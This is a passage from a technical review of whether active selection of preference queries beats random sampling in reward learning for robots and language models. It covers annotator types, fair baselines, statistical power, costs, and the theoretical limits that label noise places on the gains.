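The gain from active selection can survive real human answers. Melo and colleagues found a clear gain on the same human comparisons of summaries where Gleave and Irving had found none. Other studies with human participants have tested random selection only in simulation. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) simulated the decision-maker with a program that follows fixed rules, and acknowledges that real decision-makers are more flexible and have prior beliefs.

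Several studies have compared human and simulated answers without comparing selection rules. Christiano and colleagues found that on most Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse. Their performance was often similar to that of 40% fewer simulated labels. Human labels failed on Q*bert, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. They did better than expected on the racing game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. Each human result came from a single run.

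In *MENTOR* (2024), human and simulated annotators disagreed on 10 to 20% of queries, but policies learned at similar speeds from both on the two tasks tested. Simulation can also make a method look worse than it is. One of the baselines in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) performed much worse with simulated answers than with human ones. All of these results suggest that switching to human labels often reduces performance somewhat, but they don't show whether active selection loses more than random sampling does.

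### Language models as annotators

A language-model judge is a third kind of annotator. It has no known reward function, but its answers can be very consistent, as GPT-4's were in the experiments by Muldrew and colleagues. Some studies add human-like noise to such a judge. *DxHF* (2025) has a language model score two texts and then picks one at random, with a setting that controls how often the higher-scoring text wins. The judge's own errors remain unknown, because the setting controls only the added noise.

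A judge can also agree with a group of people more closely than those people agree with one another. In *PanicToCalm* (2025), three experts compared 50 pairs of responses to people having panic attacks. GPT-4o matched the majority's choice 88% of the time, though with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%. The experts agreed with one another only moderately (0.415, where 1 is perfect agreement). Labels from such a judge may therefore be less noisy than any one expert's, and a selection rule that works with the judge might do worse with the expert.

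A judge's errors can also follow a pattern, and active selection can make this worse. Suppose a judge adds 1 point to the longer of two responses. If the shorter response is better by 3 points, the judge still picks it 88% of the time, but if it is better by only 0.5 points, the judge picks it 38% of the time. A rule that selects close pairs will therefore select more pairs where the bias decides the answer. Asking the judge again doesn't help, because repeated answers make the reward model more confident in the wrong response.

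When a language model also grades the result, a shared bias can look like an improvement. Melikidze and colleagues used a language model to label their pairs because it made large experiments practical, and they don't present it as a full replacement for human preferences. Their scores on individual benchmarks show why the choice of grader matters. The last row comes from pairing the responses that the judge rated best and worst:

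| Pairs used for training | Maths | Following instructions | Truthfulness | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.024 | +0.028 | +0.056 | +0.077 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.011 | +0.034 | +0.013 | +0.037 |
| Judge's best and worst | +0.022 | −0.016 | +0.150 | +0.289 |

On the maths and instruction-following tests, where a program can check the answers, pairs of the judge's best- and worst-rated responses did no better than random pairs, or did worse. Their largest gain was on general requests, where another language model picks the winner. They also improved truthfulness, so a bias shared by the two judges probably doesn't fully explain the gains. But the active rules that did best in the same study also favour large gaps in quality, estimated from the same judge's labels. Human raters might therefore see a smaller improvement from those rules than the average score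 suggests.

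## What makes a comparison with random sampling fair?

A fair comparison changes only the selection rule and repeats the experiment often enough to tell a real difference from luck. Few studies of preference learning do both. Weak baselines and one-sided tuning can make active selection look better than it is, while too few runs can hide a real gain.

### Kinds of random baseline

Papers use "random" for several different procedures. Muldrew and colleagues drew random prompts and had the current model write two new responses to each. Melikidze and colleagues labelled every prompt, drawing two of 30 existing responses at random for each. A five-point lead therefore doesn't mean the same thing against these two baselines.

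In robot control, random pairs may come from everything the robot has ever done. If the active rule scores only the latest clips, part of its lead comes from fresher data. For example, if the current policy produced a tenth of the stored clips, only 1% of random pairs compare two current clips. Drawing the random pairs from the same clips that the rule scores removes this advantage.

These papers usually leave out two easy improvements on plain random sampling. Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups, for example by topic, and draws the same number from each. With ten equal groups and 100 plain random draws, any one group could easily get as few as 4 or as many as 16, while stratified sampling gives it exactly 10. Deduplication removes near copies before sampling. When Clarke filled half of a pool with copies of one pair, BALD avoided the copies and random sampling didn't, but deleting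 them first would have worked as well.

A more elaborate baseline isn't necessarily stronger. Melikidze and colleagues also tested the method used to build the UltraFeedback dataset, in which a judge scores four random responses and the best is paired with one of the others. This method needs twice as many scores per prompt as a random pair, but the resulting policy gained 0.036, compared with 0.046 with random pairs.

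A baseline can also use information that it shouldn't have. Zhao and Jun represented each pair as the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. Most of their rules ignore the order of the two responses, but selective sampling, one of their baselines, takes the first pair in which the preferred response isn't confidently predicted to be better. It therefore uses the preference label to decide whether to request that label. Selective sampling still did worst in their test of picking good responses, so the leak doesn't explain their own rule's lead. Shuffling the order of each pair before scoring would prevent the leak.

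### Tuning only one side

Every setting that experimenters try is another chance to get a lucky run. If 12 settings are equally good, the best of 12 runs will still score about 1.6 standard deviations above average. Melikidze and colleagues tuned only the active rules, with 12 settings each. Their five-seed reruns make it possible to check how much of the headline gain luck could explain:

| Rule and what it trained | Standard deviation between runs | Expected luck from 12 tries | Drop from headline to five-run average |
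|---|---|---|---|
| DRTS, policy | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| DeltaUCB, policy | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| DRTS, reward model | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| DeltaUCB, reward model | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.057 |

Luck is enough to explain the drops for DRTS, but not those for DeltaUCB.

Training settings such as the learning rate affect the results of both methods. Melikidze and colleagues tuned theirs for DPO on UltraFeedback's original pairs, which neither random sampling nor an active rule had chosen. Muldrew and colleagues gave every rule the same number of passes through the data, 50 for film reviews and 70 for summaries, based on when training usually converged. Using the same settings is a reasonable default, but pairs with large reward gaps may need a different number of passes than random ones. A safer procedure is to give each method the same number of tuning trials, choose the settings on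 separate tasks, and rerun the best ones with new seeds.

Experimenters also choose when to stop, and that choice can change the measured gain. In the film-review test by Muldrew and colleagues, stopping at 256 labels would have shown three times the gain of stopping at 768. The size of the random warm-up can also change the result, because only active selection depends on it. Experimenters can fix the stopping point and warm-up size in advance, or report the whole learning curve for several warm-up sizes.

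### How many runs a result needs

Two runs of the same method rarely give the same score. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ the true difference between two methods, the number of runs each method needs is about

2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/δ)² = 15.7 · (σ/δ)².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a difference of 1.5 points takes about 16 runs per method, and a difference of 0.5 points takes about 141. Read the other way, and allowing for the difficulty of estimating σ from few runs, the same standard deviation gives:

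| Runs per method | 3 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection | 4.6 points | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

A standard deviation of 1.5 points is realistic, if slightly optimistic, for language models. The standard errors that Muldrew and colleagues report for random sampling imply standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.6 points. The intervals that Gleave and Irving report for reward models trained on all their data imply 1.3 to 2.4 points on Reddit summaries. The model they used for active selection was at the top of that range, and if it varied as much with fewer labels, their five runs would have missed a real gain of 3 points about 60% of the time.

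Oh and colleagues used three runs per method. In their harmlessness tests, the median standard deviation of the win rate was 2.9 points, so a typical comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B did 18.7 points better after random sampling, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 21 points, so three runs were enough to establish a difference. With Beaver as the judge, Gemma-2B did 21 points better after active selection, but the runs varied so much that the interval extends from 24 points worse to 66 points better.

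Some thresholds for significance are too lenient. Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference of 0.008 between policies as significant. With a standard deviation of 0.006, two runs of the same method would differ by more than that about a third of the time. A test at the 5% level would require a difference of about 0.017.

### Shared seeds, intervals and many tasks

Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. In each pair, both methods start from the same initial weights, warm-up labels and train-test split, and the analysis uses the difference between their scores. If the paired scores have correlation ρ, the comparison needs 15.7 · (1 − ρ) · (σ/δ)² pairs. With a correlation of 0.8, detecting a difference of 0.5 points takes about 28 pairs instead of 141 unpaired runs per method.

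Pairing runs by seed helps only if the seed causes much of the variation between runs. When Melikidze and colleagues trained reward models repeatedly on the same data, the standard deviation was 0.011 with different seeds and 0.004 with the same seed, so sharing seeds could remove much of the noise. For DPO policies, the figures were 0.003 and 0.004, so the seed made no difference and the noise came from the computing system itself. In a real comparison, the two methods' results will also be less correlated because the methods train on different preference pairs.

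Experimenters can also test every method on the same items. Zhao and Jun reused the same candidate responses and judges' scores for every method, so differences between selection rules couldn't come from one rule getting easier candidates.

Many papers report bootstrap intervals. To compute one, a program resamples the completed runs with replacement thousands of times, averages each sample, and takes the middle 95% of those averages. These intervals are too narrow when there are few runs. With five runs, a simple bootstrap interval is typically about 37% narrower than the standard interval based on the t distribution. Gleave and Irving used bootstrap intervals for their five-run learning curves, so their null result looks more precise than it is.

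An interval also covers only the kind of variation that the runs include. Zhao and Jun's 50 runs used different random splits of one dataset, and any two training pools shared about 80% of their pairs. Their intervals don't show what would happen with new prompts or different annotators. Similarly, Zhou and Biyik calculated intervals over 12 seeds on a fixed set of 12 tasks. To estimate the gain on a new task, they would have to resample the tasks too.

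Testing many tasks produces false positives. With 27 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is 75%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p value exceeds its threshold.

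The choice of correction for multiple comparisons can change which results count as significant. Zhou and Biyik tested whether active selection helped each of five types of reward model. The p value for the Laplace method was 0.011, which misses Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.01 but passes Holm's cut-off of 0.017 for the third-smallest p value. Correction can also remove results that look significant on their own. Muldrew and colleagues compared the certainty rule with random sampling at eight combinations of task and budget. When Holm's correction is applied to their rounded figures, the gains on reviews with 256 or more labels remain significant, but the gains on summaries don't.

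Correcting for 27 tests roughly doubles the number of runs needed, from 16 to 31 in the earlier example. A single overall test, planned in advance, avoids this increase. Random sampling led 17–10 across the 27 settings that Oh and colleagues tested. If each result were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would happen about 25% of the time. The count is therefore good evidence against a consistent advantage for active selection, but weak evidence that random sampling is better.

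### What the same money would buy

Comparing active selection with random sampling at equal label counts is fair only if labels are the main cost. Active selection also requires generating and scoring candidates, and sometimes the annotator has to wait. A fairer test adds up these costs and gives random sampling the extra labels that the same money would buy.

The number of candidates can be large. Muldrew and colleagues needed 256 responses to label 128 pairs of summaries with random sampling, or two per label. The certainty rule required two responses to each of 2,048 prompts, or 32 per label. The rule that also used entropy first required eight responses to each of 8,192 prompts, which added 512 per label for a total of 544.

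Here is what that would mean with invented prices. Each response costs 0.1 cents to generate and score. A comparison takes a person five minutes, the figure that Gleave and Irving assumed, so it costs $10 for a physician paid $120 an hour and $1.25 for a crowd worker paid $15. A language-model judge charges 0.2 cents. The table shows how many random labels would cost the same as 1,000 active ones:

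| Annotator | 32 responses per label | 544 responses per label | 32 responses and a 30-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1,003 | 1,054 | 1,103 |
| Crowd worker | 1,024 | 1,433 | 1,124 |
| Language-model judge | 8,500 | 136,500 | 8,500 |

Paying the physician to wait 30 seconds costs about twice as much as generating all 544 responses. Larger batches would reduce the waiting but might include redundant queries. With the language-model judge, generating responses costs far more than labelling them. On summaries, the certainty rule needed half as many labels as random sampling to reach a 56% win rate. At these prices, halving the labels would be worthwhile with either human annotator, but not with the judge.

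Retraining also adds computation. Muldrew and colleagues restarted training after every 128 labels, so reaching 512 labels took 2.5 times as much training as a single run on all 512. They did this for random sampling too, so that its responses also came from the latest model. A team that drew all its random pairs from the original model could train just once, but it would lose the benefit of fresh responses. In a preliminary test on film reviews with three seeds, Muldrew and colleagues took one training step on each new batch instead of restarting, and the certainty rule still beat random sampling.

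Tuning can also require labels that the reported budget leaves out. Melikidze and colleagues had the judge score all 30 responses to every prompt beforehand, so trying another setting required no new labels. With human annotators, each of 12 settings could require 60,000 new comparisons, or 720,000 in total. A method that needs this much tuning saves labels only if the same settings work on the next project.

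A study that compares different types of model should also give each the same amount of computation. Zhou and Biyik represented uncertainty with five networks for the ensemble but 100 samples for every other method. They then repeated the test with five samples for the other methods, and their Kalman filter still did best.

### An audit of eight studies

| Study | Random baseline | Runs and uncertainty | Tuning | Annotator | Costs reported |
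|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Random clip pairs, same ensemble | 3 or 5, no significance tests | Same settings for both | Simulated | Price of labels and computing |
| Gleave and Irving | Random pairs from a fixed dataset | 5, bootstrap intervals | No separate tuning described | People | Estimated annotator time |
| Muldrew and colleagues | Random prompts, fresh responses | 9, standard errors | Same number of passes for all | GPT-4 | Sample sizes, but no times or prices |
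| Duan and colleagues | Checkpoints from one run on shuffled data | 1 for random sampling | Active thresholds chosen on the test benchmark | Language model | Number of labels |
| Zhou and Biyik | Random pairs from the same pool, same model | 12 per task, bootstrap intervals | Same model for both | Mostly simulated | Running time for both |
| Oh and colleagues | Random pairs of fresh responses | 3, standard deviations | Same training settings for both | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Time per cycle for both |
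| Melikidze and colleagues | Random pair for each prompt | 5 for the two new rules, no repeats shown for random sampling | Active rules only | Language model | Computing time by stage |
| Zhao and Jun | Random pairs from a fixed dataset | 50 splits, confidence intervals | No separate tuning described | People | Number of labels |

Most of the studies changed only the selection rule, so badly matched baselines can't explain all the positive results. The two studies where active selection had the most obvious tuning advantage, by Duan and colleagues and by Melikidze and colleagues, both reported gains for it. The positive results with the most runs, from Zhao and Jun and from Zhou and Biyik, concern reward model accuracy rather than policy behaviour. None of the eight studies gave random sampling extra labels to match the total resources active selection used.

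The null results have a different weakness, which is that they come from fewer runs. Gleave and Irving used five and Oh and colleagues used three, while the positive results from Muldrew et al., Zhou et al. and Zhao et al. used at least nine. Low statistical power could therefore explain part of the apparent conflict. Five runs are enough to make a very large gain unlikely, but "no significant difference" doesn't mean the two methods are equally good.

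To show that active selection adds little, a study has to specify the smallest gain that would matter and then rule out a gain that large. Suppose that gain is 1 point and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5. If the methods are equal, each method needs about 28 runs for an 80% chance that a one-sided 95% upper bound on the gain will fall below 1 point.

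## Why do the gains shrink from robots to language models?

Two explanations fit the evidence best. First, human judgments of text are so noisy that even a well-chosen query is often only modestly better than an average one. Second, fine-tuned language models are poor at identifying the better queries. Other explanations, such as the number of parameters or the use of a fixed pool, may contribute, but each conflicts with at least one experiment. Some of the apparent shrinkage may also be due to limited testing, since the language-model studies that found no gain used few runs.

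### A ceiling on the savings

Choosing queries can't save many labels if all the queries are about equally useful. As a rough guide,

largest saving ≈ information from the best query / information from an average query.

If one pair in ten provided 0.53 bits and the rest nothing, a random query would provide 0.053 bits on average, so choosing queries could reduce the number of labels needed by up to tenfold. If instead every pair provided between 0.03 and 0.06 bits, with a mean of 0.045, the best query would provide only a third more than the average one, and perfect selection would save at most a quarter of the labels.

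These figures are illustrative. The formula assumes that the rule identifies the best queries, that the pool contains enough of them, that their answers don't repeat one another, and that every bit matters equally to the final score.

The ratio can also change during learning, which is how binary search achieves its exponential saving. When a commuter's price limit could be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best question provides 1 bit and a random one provides 0.72 bits, a ratio of 1.4. Once the limit is known to lie in an interval of width 1/64, the best question still provides 1 bit, but a random one provides only 0.011 bits because the price it asks about is nearly always outside that interval. The ratio is then 89, and it doubles with each further answer.

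Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, derived a similar ceiling for logistic regression, the method that also underlies the Bradley–Terry model. An answer's information about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when either answer is equally likely. If the best possible model is well calibrated and wrong a share Err of the time, the average of p(1 − p) lies between Err/2 and Err. Random sampling therefore needs between

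1/(4 · Err) and 1/(2 · Err)

times as many labels as a rule that picks the closest calls. The result holds in the limit of many labels, and it assumes that close calls are as varied in their other features as the rest of the data.

On 21 real datasets, the saving in labels from active selection had a correlation of 0.79 with the inverse of the classifier's error rate. Where the error rate was below 10%, random sampling needed at least three times as many labels as active selection. In simulations with two clusters of points, the saving was less than 1.1-fold when the clusters overlapped so much that even the best possible classifier would be wrong 21% of the time, and more than fivefold when that figure was 1%.

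The formula gives a rough comparison between robots and language. The robot rows below use the error rates of Zhou and Biyik's simulated annotators. The language rows use the errors of the largest reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which were trained on human preferences.

| Setting | Error of the best model | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|
| Control tasks, most reliable simulated annotator | 5% | 5 to 10 times |
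| Control tasks, least reliable simulated annotator | 15% | 1.7 to 3.3 times |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 20.5% | 1.2 to 2.4 times |
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 28.5% | 1 to 1.8 times |

Melo and colleagues needed 33% fewer labels on Reddit summaries, a 1.5-fold saving that falls within the predicted range. Dwaracherla and colleagues reported a tenfold saving, far above the range for either language task, perhaps partly because they measured how well the model picked the best of 100 responses, not how often it ranked a pair correctly.

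The assumption that close calls are the most useful also fits preference queries badly, because a comparison of two nearly identical responses is close but useless. Usefulness can therefore vary more between pairs than p(1 − p) suggests, so a good selection rule has more room to improve on random sampling.

Gleave and Irving suggested that the comparisons in their dataset might have been similarly informative, in which case no selection rule could have done much better than random sampling. Researchers could test this explanation by using a well-trained model to estimate how informative each comparison is in several pools. The explanation would fail if active selection saved no more in pools where the estimates varied widely than in pools where they were uniform.

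### What theory predicts about noise

Theorists reached a similar conclusion by asking how many labels any active learner needs when the labels are noisy. Let η be the error rate of the best model available, and let ε be how close to that rate the learner must get. Kääriäinen proved in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (2006) that for some data, every active learner needs on the order of η²/ε² labels. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford strengthened this to dη²/ε² in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008), where d is the VC dimension, a measure of the models' complexity. The corresponding bound for random sampling is dη/ε², which is larger by a factor of 1/η. That factor doesn't grow as the learner aims for greater accuracy.

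The proof shows why the saving is limited. With η = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, 56% of the data are copies of one question with an obvious answer. The other 44% are spread over questions on which annotators split about 54.5 to 45.5, and the learner has to find the majority answer to most of them. An active learner can skip the obvious question, which makes each label about 2.3 times as useful. But it still has to ask the closely split questions many times, and halving ε takes about four times as many labels with either method, compared with one more label in binary search without noise.

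This is a worst case, in which the noise can fall anywhere. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, explain how the result depends on the kind of error. Exponential savings are still possible for suitable classes of models if annotators answer each question wrongly with the same fixed probability below one half and one of the models is exactly right. If no model is exactly right, the savings can disappear even when the annotators never make a mistake. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy quote Kääriäinen's conclusion that "exponential savings should not be expected in realistic models of active learning".

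Occasional careless answers are therefore less of an obstacle in principle than a reward model that omits something people care about. Incomplete reward models affect robots too, but most robot simulations exclude the problem by drawing the true reward from the same family of reward functions that the learner fits.

The Bradley–Terry model lies between these cases because its noise is concentrated near ties. Castro and Nowak analysed this kind of noise in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*. When the probability of an answer passes smoothly through one half, as it does in the logistic curve, the extra error with a single feature and n labels falls as 1/n for active learning and 1/n^(2/3) for random sampling. Ignoring constants, 10,000 chosen labels would reduce this error as much as a million random ones.

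The advantage at a given budget shrinks quickly as the boundary between the two answers becomes more complex. With ten features and a boundary that can take almost any continuous shape, 10,000 chosen labels are equivalent to about 23,000 random ones under the same formulas. A weighted sum of features has a much simpler boundary and should keep more of the advantage, which fits the success of active selection with simple robot rewards.

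Even under these bounds, the best active learner beats random sampling for every class of models with arbitrary noise, as Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*. The main term in the number of labels it needs is smaller by a factor proportional to η. Noise alone therefore can't explain why a selection rule shows no gain or does harm, but the rules used in practice may be far from the best possible one.

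How researchers score a model may also hide some of the gain. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy show that exponential savings in labels can return if the learner may decline to predict, even when the penalty for declining is only slightly lower than the expected penalty for a random guess. The learner can then leave near-ties unresolved instead of using most of its labels on them. Tests of reward models usually require a winner for every pair, so a model gets no credit for recognising a near-tie.

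Small experiments by Beygelzimer and colleagues roughly fit the theory. Their active method requested 44% of the available labels on a dataset where its error was 9%, and 82% on one where its error was 29%. A stricter test would keep the pairs and models the same and change only the noise, for example by replacing single answers with the majority of several. If active selection didn't save more labels with cleaner answers, noise couldn't be the main limit on its gains.

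### One person or many

Robots usually learn from one user, while language datasets combine the answers of many people. A model with a single reward can't represent two people who want opposite things, so their disagreement raises the error of even the best model and lowers the maximum gain from active selection. And because no model in the class is exactly right, the gain can disappear even when everyone answers carefully.

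Ensembles don't solve this problem. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that disagreement among models can't substitute for disagreement among people. A model's uncertainty can be high in cases that people find obvious and low in cases that people dispute.

In Zhou and Biyik's experiment with crowd workers, the gains from active selection disappeared, which is consistent with this explanation. But Zhao and Jun found gains on answers pooled from many people, as did Melo and colleagues, so having many annotators doesn't always eliminate them. To measure the effect, researchers could collect several thousand answers from one person and the same number from a crowd, using the same set of candidate queries. Equal gains from active selection in both cases would count against this explanation.

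### Too many parameters to track

The learner also has to find the useful queries, which requires a good estimate of its own uncertainty. With simple robot rewards, about a thousand sampled weight vectors can represent that uncertainty. If the vectors point in random directions and there are five features, about one in 80 lies within 30 degrees of the true weights, so a thousand samples include about a dozen. With 50 features, fewer than one in a thousand trillion is that close. Better sampling methods reduce this difficulty by concentrating on plausible weights, but a neural network has far more than 50 parameters.

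But the number of parameters can't fully explain the smaller gains. Zhao and Jun's linear layer had a weight for every feature of a language model, far more weights than any of the simple robot rewards had, and active selection still helped. They didn't need to sample the weights because a linear model has a formula for the confidence interval around each reward gap. The difficulty seems to come from parameters whose interactions can't be described by a simple formula. One test would be to add features to a linear model while keeping the data and noise the same. If the gains from active selection fell steeply, that would show that the number of parameters matters by itself.

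### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Ensembles avoid having to sample every parameter, but they work only if their members make different mistakes. Gleave and Irving suspected that their copies of one language model were too alike. They also proposed that there is a trade-off, since a reward model must stay close to the pretrained model to benefit from it, while an ensemble needs members that differ.

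Eisenstein and colleagues tested the first part of this idea. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each version into a reward model five times. For a given task and size, all 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when one was used to pick the best of several responses, models from the same pretraining run gave its choice higher scores than models from other runs did. This gap didn't disappear in the larger models.

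Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs were more reliable for training policies, but their members still shared some errors. For example, all members gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Members would disagree little about such a reply, so a selection rule based on disagreement would rarely select it for human feedback.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) found that an ensemble's diversity falls as a power law as its members share more of their training. Disagreement between members also misses any error caused by the models being too small, because that error affects them all. The paper found that this error shrinks faster than disagreement as models grow, so ensembles should capture a larger share of the uncertainty in bigger models.

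Shared errors occur in robotics too. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) studied predictions of a robot's movements by an ensemble whose members share most of one network. Training the members separately roughly halved their overconfidence over 100 steps, but it was still a factor of 5.2. Ranges that should have contained the true outcome 68% of the time contained it 15% of the time. But a rule that picks the queries with the most disagreement needs only the right ranking, so underestimating uncertainty by the same factor everywhere wouldn't change its choices.

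The main evidence against this explanation comes from reward models with frozen features. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a common way to estimate reward uncertainty is to train several small networks on the features of one pretrained language model. These networks share all of their pretraining, yet several studies that used them found that active selection helped. Sharing a pretrained model therefore doesn't necessarily make an ensemble useless. Its usefulness seems to depend on whether its members differ in the part that is still being trained.

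The networks in a small ensemble can also appear to disagree when they don't. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, so one network might score two responses 2 and 1 while another scores them 7 and 6. Their scores for the first response differ by 5 points, but they agree on how much better it is than the second. The selection rule therefore has to measure disagreement about the difference between the two scores, or training has to keep the networks' scores from shifting by different constants.

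Eisenstein and colleagues released their separately pretrained models, so researchers could test the effect of shared pretraining directly. They could run active selection on the same pool of comparisons, once with five of these models and once with five fine-tuned copies of one. If neither ensemble beat random sampling, shared pretraining probably wouldn't be the reason the copies failed to.

### Pretraining, pools and budgets

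Pretraining may leave a language model less to learn from comparisons. Gleave and Irving cite earlier work in which 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach a language model a writing style that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time. If randomly chosen comparisons already work this well, choosing them better can add only a few points.

But a smaller lead in points doesn't necessarily mean a smaller saving in labels. Pretraining improves both active and random learners, and good features can make uncertainty estimates useful sooner. Zhao and Jun's gains came from a model that relied entirely on pretrained features. One could test this by applying the same selection rule to features from language models with increasing amounts of pretraining. If the saving in labels didn't fall, this explanation would account only for the smaller lead.

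Large budgets have a similar effect. Suppose the error in the estimated rewards under random sampling falls with the square root of the number of labels, from 1 at 100 labels to 0.1 at 10,000. A rule that doubles the information from each label divides the error by 1.4. Its error is therefore lower by 0.29 at 100 labels but only by 0.029 at 10,000, although it saves half the labels in both cases. This advantage is much easier to detect in a robot study that stops after 50 answers than in a language-model study with 10,000. Reporting the share of labels saved at several budgets would show whether the saving declines or just becomes harder to detect.

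Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that their method with 1 million labels would match offline training with 1 billion. The noise bounds don't rule out such a large saving, because they apply to comparisons between two ways of choosing from the same data, and the offline method also lacks fresh responses.

In robotics, the learning algorithm can often construct a new query, while many language experiments pick from existing comparisons. Picking one of 16 pairs, as Gleave and Irving did, can make a rare kind of informative pair at most 16 times as common as it would be under random sampling. Increasing the number of candidates from 16 to several thousand, with everything else fixed, would show how much this limit matters.

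Constructing queries is also less useful when answers are noisy. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies a learner that must find a flat boundary between two classes and can ask about any point. Without noise, the learner can find a rare class quickly by asking about points extremely far from the centre. But even an exponentially small amount of noise can make those answers useless. The practical evidence is mixed, since a fixed pool sometimes worked better than constructed queries for robots, and Zhao and Jun's gains came from a fixed dataset.

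### Cases that cut across the divide

Experiments with neural rewards in control tasks, or with linear rewards on language features, help separate these explanations because they share some conditions with the robot studies and some with the language-model studies.

| Study | Reward model | Who answered | Active selection against random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues, robot arm | Gaussian process on two features | Individual users | 74% accuracy against 62% |
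| Christiano and colleagues | Neural networks trained from scratch | Simulated annotator without errors | Better on around three-quarters of tasks, by Gleave and Irving's count |
| Zhou and Biyik | Neural networks, five ways of estimating uncertainty | Simulated annotator with errors | Significant gain with three of the five |
| Zhou and Biyik | Neural networks | Crowd workers | No gain |
| Zhao and Jun | Linear layer on frozen language features | Many people | More accurate predictions |
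| Gleave and Irving | Fine-tuned language model | Many people | No significant gain |

Gains are already less consistent in control tasks when the reward model is a neural network, even without text, pretrained language models or human disagreement. In Zhou and Biyik's simulations, the gain ranged from large to none depending on how the network represented its uncertainty. This is good evidence that the learner's uncertainty estimates matter, though better estimates didn't always bring larger gains.

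Active selection still produced a gain in Zhao and Jun's experiment, which had nearly all the conditions that might be expected to prevent one in language: noisy answers from many people, a fixed pool, pretrained features and a large number of weights. The clearest difference from Gleave and Irving's failed attempt is that Zhao and Jun trained only a linear layer, so the model could calculate its uncertainty directly. The two studies also used different datasets, selection rules and numbers of runs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

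Noise better explains the size of the gains. If noise is the main limit, savings should be modest on human judgments of text, even with good uncertainty estimates, and much larger when the answers are reliable. Oh and colleagues' negative result with DPO does little to distinguish the explanations, because their rule favoured confident predictions instead of informative queries.

An experiment on the Reddit comparisons could test both explanations. It would apply the same selection rule to a frozen and a fine-tuned language model, and train each on single human answers and on the majority of several answers to the same pairs. If poor uncertainty estimates eliminate the gain, the frozen model should benefit more from active selection than the fine-tuned one, with either kind of label. If noise limits the gain, majority labels should increase it, at least for the frozen model.
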